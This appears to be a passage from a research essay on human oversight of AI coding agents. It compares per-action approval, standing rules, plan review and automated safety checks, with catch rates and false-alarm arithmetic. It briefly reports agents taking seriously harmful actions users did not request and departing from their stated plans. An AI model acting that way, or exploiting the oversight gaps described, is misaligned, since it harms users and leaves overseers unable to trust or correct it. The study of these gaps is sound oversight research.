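Even successful training might leave people far behind an automated check. The rise from 28% to 51% after feedback in *Looks Fine to Me* is a gain of about 0.62 on the z scale. The same gain would take Anthropic's testers from 13.6% to about 32% of dangerous commands, well short of the check's 89%. The tasks are too different for this to be a forecast, but it gives a sense of how much a course would have to achieve. An employer would also have to train every user, and repeat the training if its effect wore off.

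Asking people less often is the simplest redesign, but it doesn't guarantee better protection. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved each action. A second group had a model review the actions. The third group began by writing standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

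The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for the group asked to approve each action and about 54% for the group with automated review. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually approved the action when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, a person had explicitly approved 133. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) likewise found in a simulation that reducing prompts helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

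In Yan's study, people who judged every action did about as well as the automated review, which suggests that Anthropic's result depends on its setting. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, so they had little time to tire, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. They also judged whether each action went beyond what the user had asked for, which may be easier for a person than judging the danger of a technical command.

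Overseers can also review an agent's plan. Programmers rejected 39% of plans and only 3% of commands, so they evidently pay more attention to plans. But many of those rejections may have had nothing to do with danger, since people also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. An agent can also depart from its plan, yet the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews often treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. Plan review is therefore better for catching mistakes about the goal than mistakes in carrying it out.

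Automated checks have the strongest results so far. In addition to the experiment with planted commands, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and another AI model graded the sessions. Still, the result agrees with the experiment and comes from people doing their own work.

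### The cases that still reach a person

People still oversee an agent when an automated check screens its actions. In auto mode, the agent usually looks for a safer route after the check blocks an action, but it may also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

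People may be bad at reviewing commands that an automated check has blocked. The testers approved 800 of the 937 planted commands that the check blocked (85%), so most would have gone ahead if the check had passed them to the testers as ordinary prompts. A label saying that the check had blocked the command would presumably make people more careful, but the experiment did not include one.

The testers also caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well. Having both the testers and the check review every command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

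False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of safe ones. It would then block about five commands per 1,000, and only 18% of those would be dangerous. That is close to the earlier gun detector example, in which 15% of alerts were true, and it creates the same temptation to overrule every alert.

However, five cases are much easier to review properly than 1,000. Reviewing 1,000 prompts at 16 seconds each would take almost four and a half hours, whereas reviewing five cases at five minutes each would take 25 minutes. In five minutes, the overseer could read the code that a command would run, compare it with the request and ask a colleague. Because almost one case in five would be dangerous, the overseer would also see real errors often enough to learn from them, provided that someone told them the outcome.

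Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but argue that they are not enough, because people who rely on agents can lose the skill to judge them. They recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Advanced programmers did better in *Looks Fine to Me*, which supports the idea that this skill matters, but nobody has shown that practicing without AI would preserve it.

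Redesign therefore makes training more practical, because an employer could focus it on the people who judge blocked or irreversible actions. These people could practise on past blocks, both correct and mistaken, with the information they would have at work, and then be told whether each block was correct.
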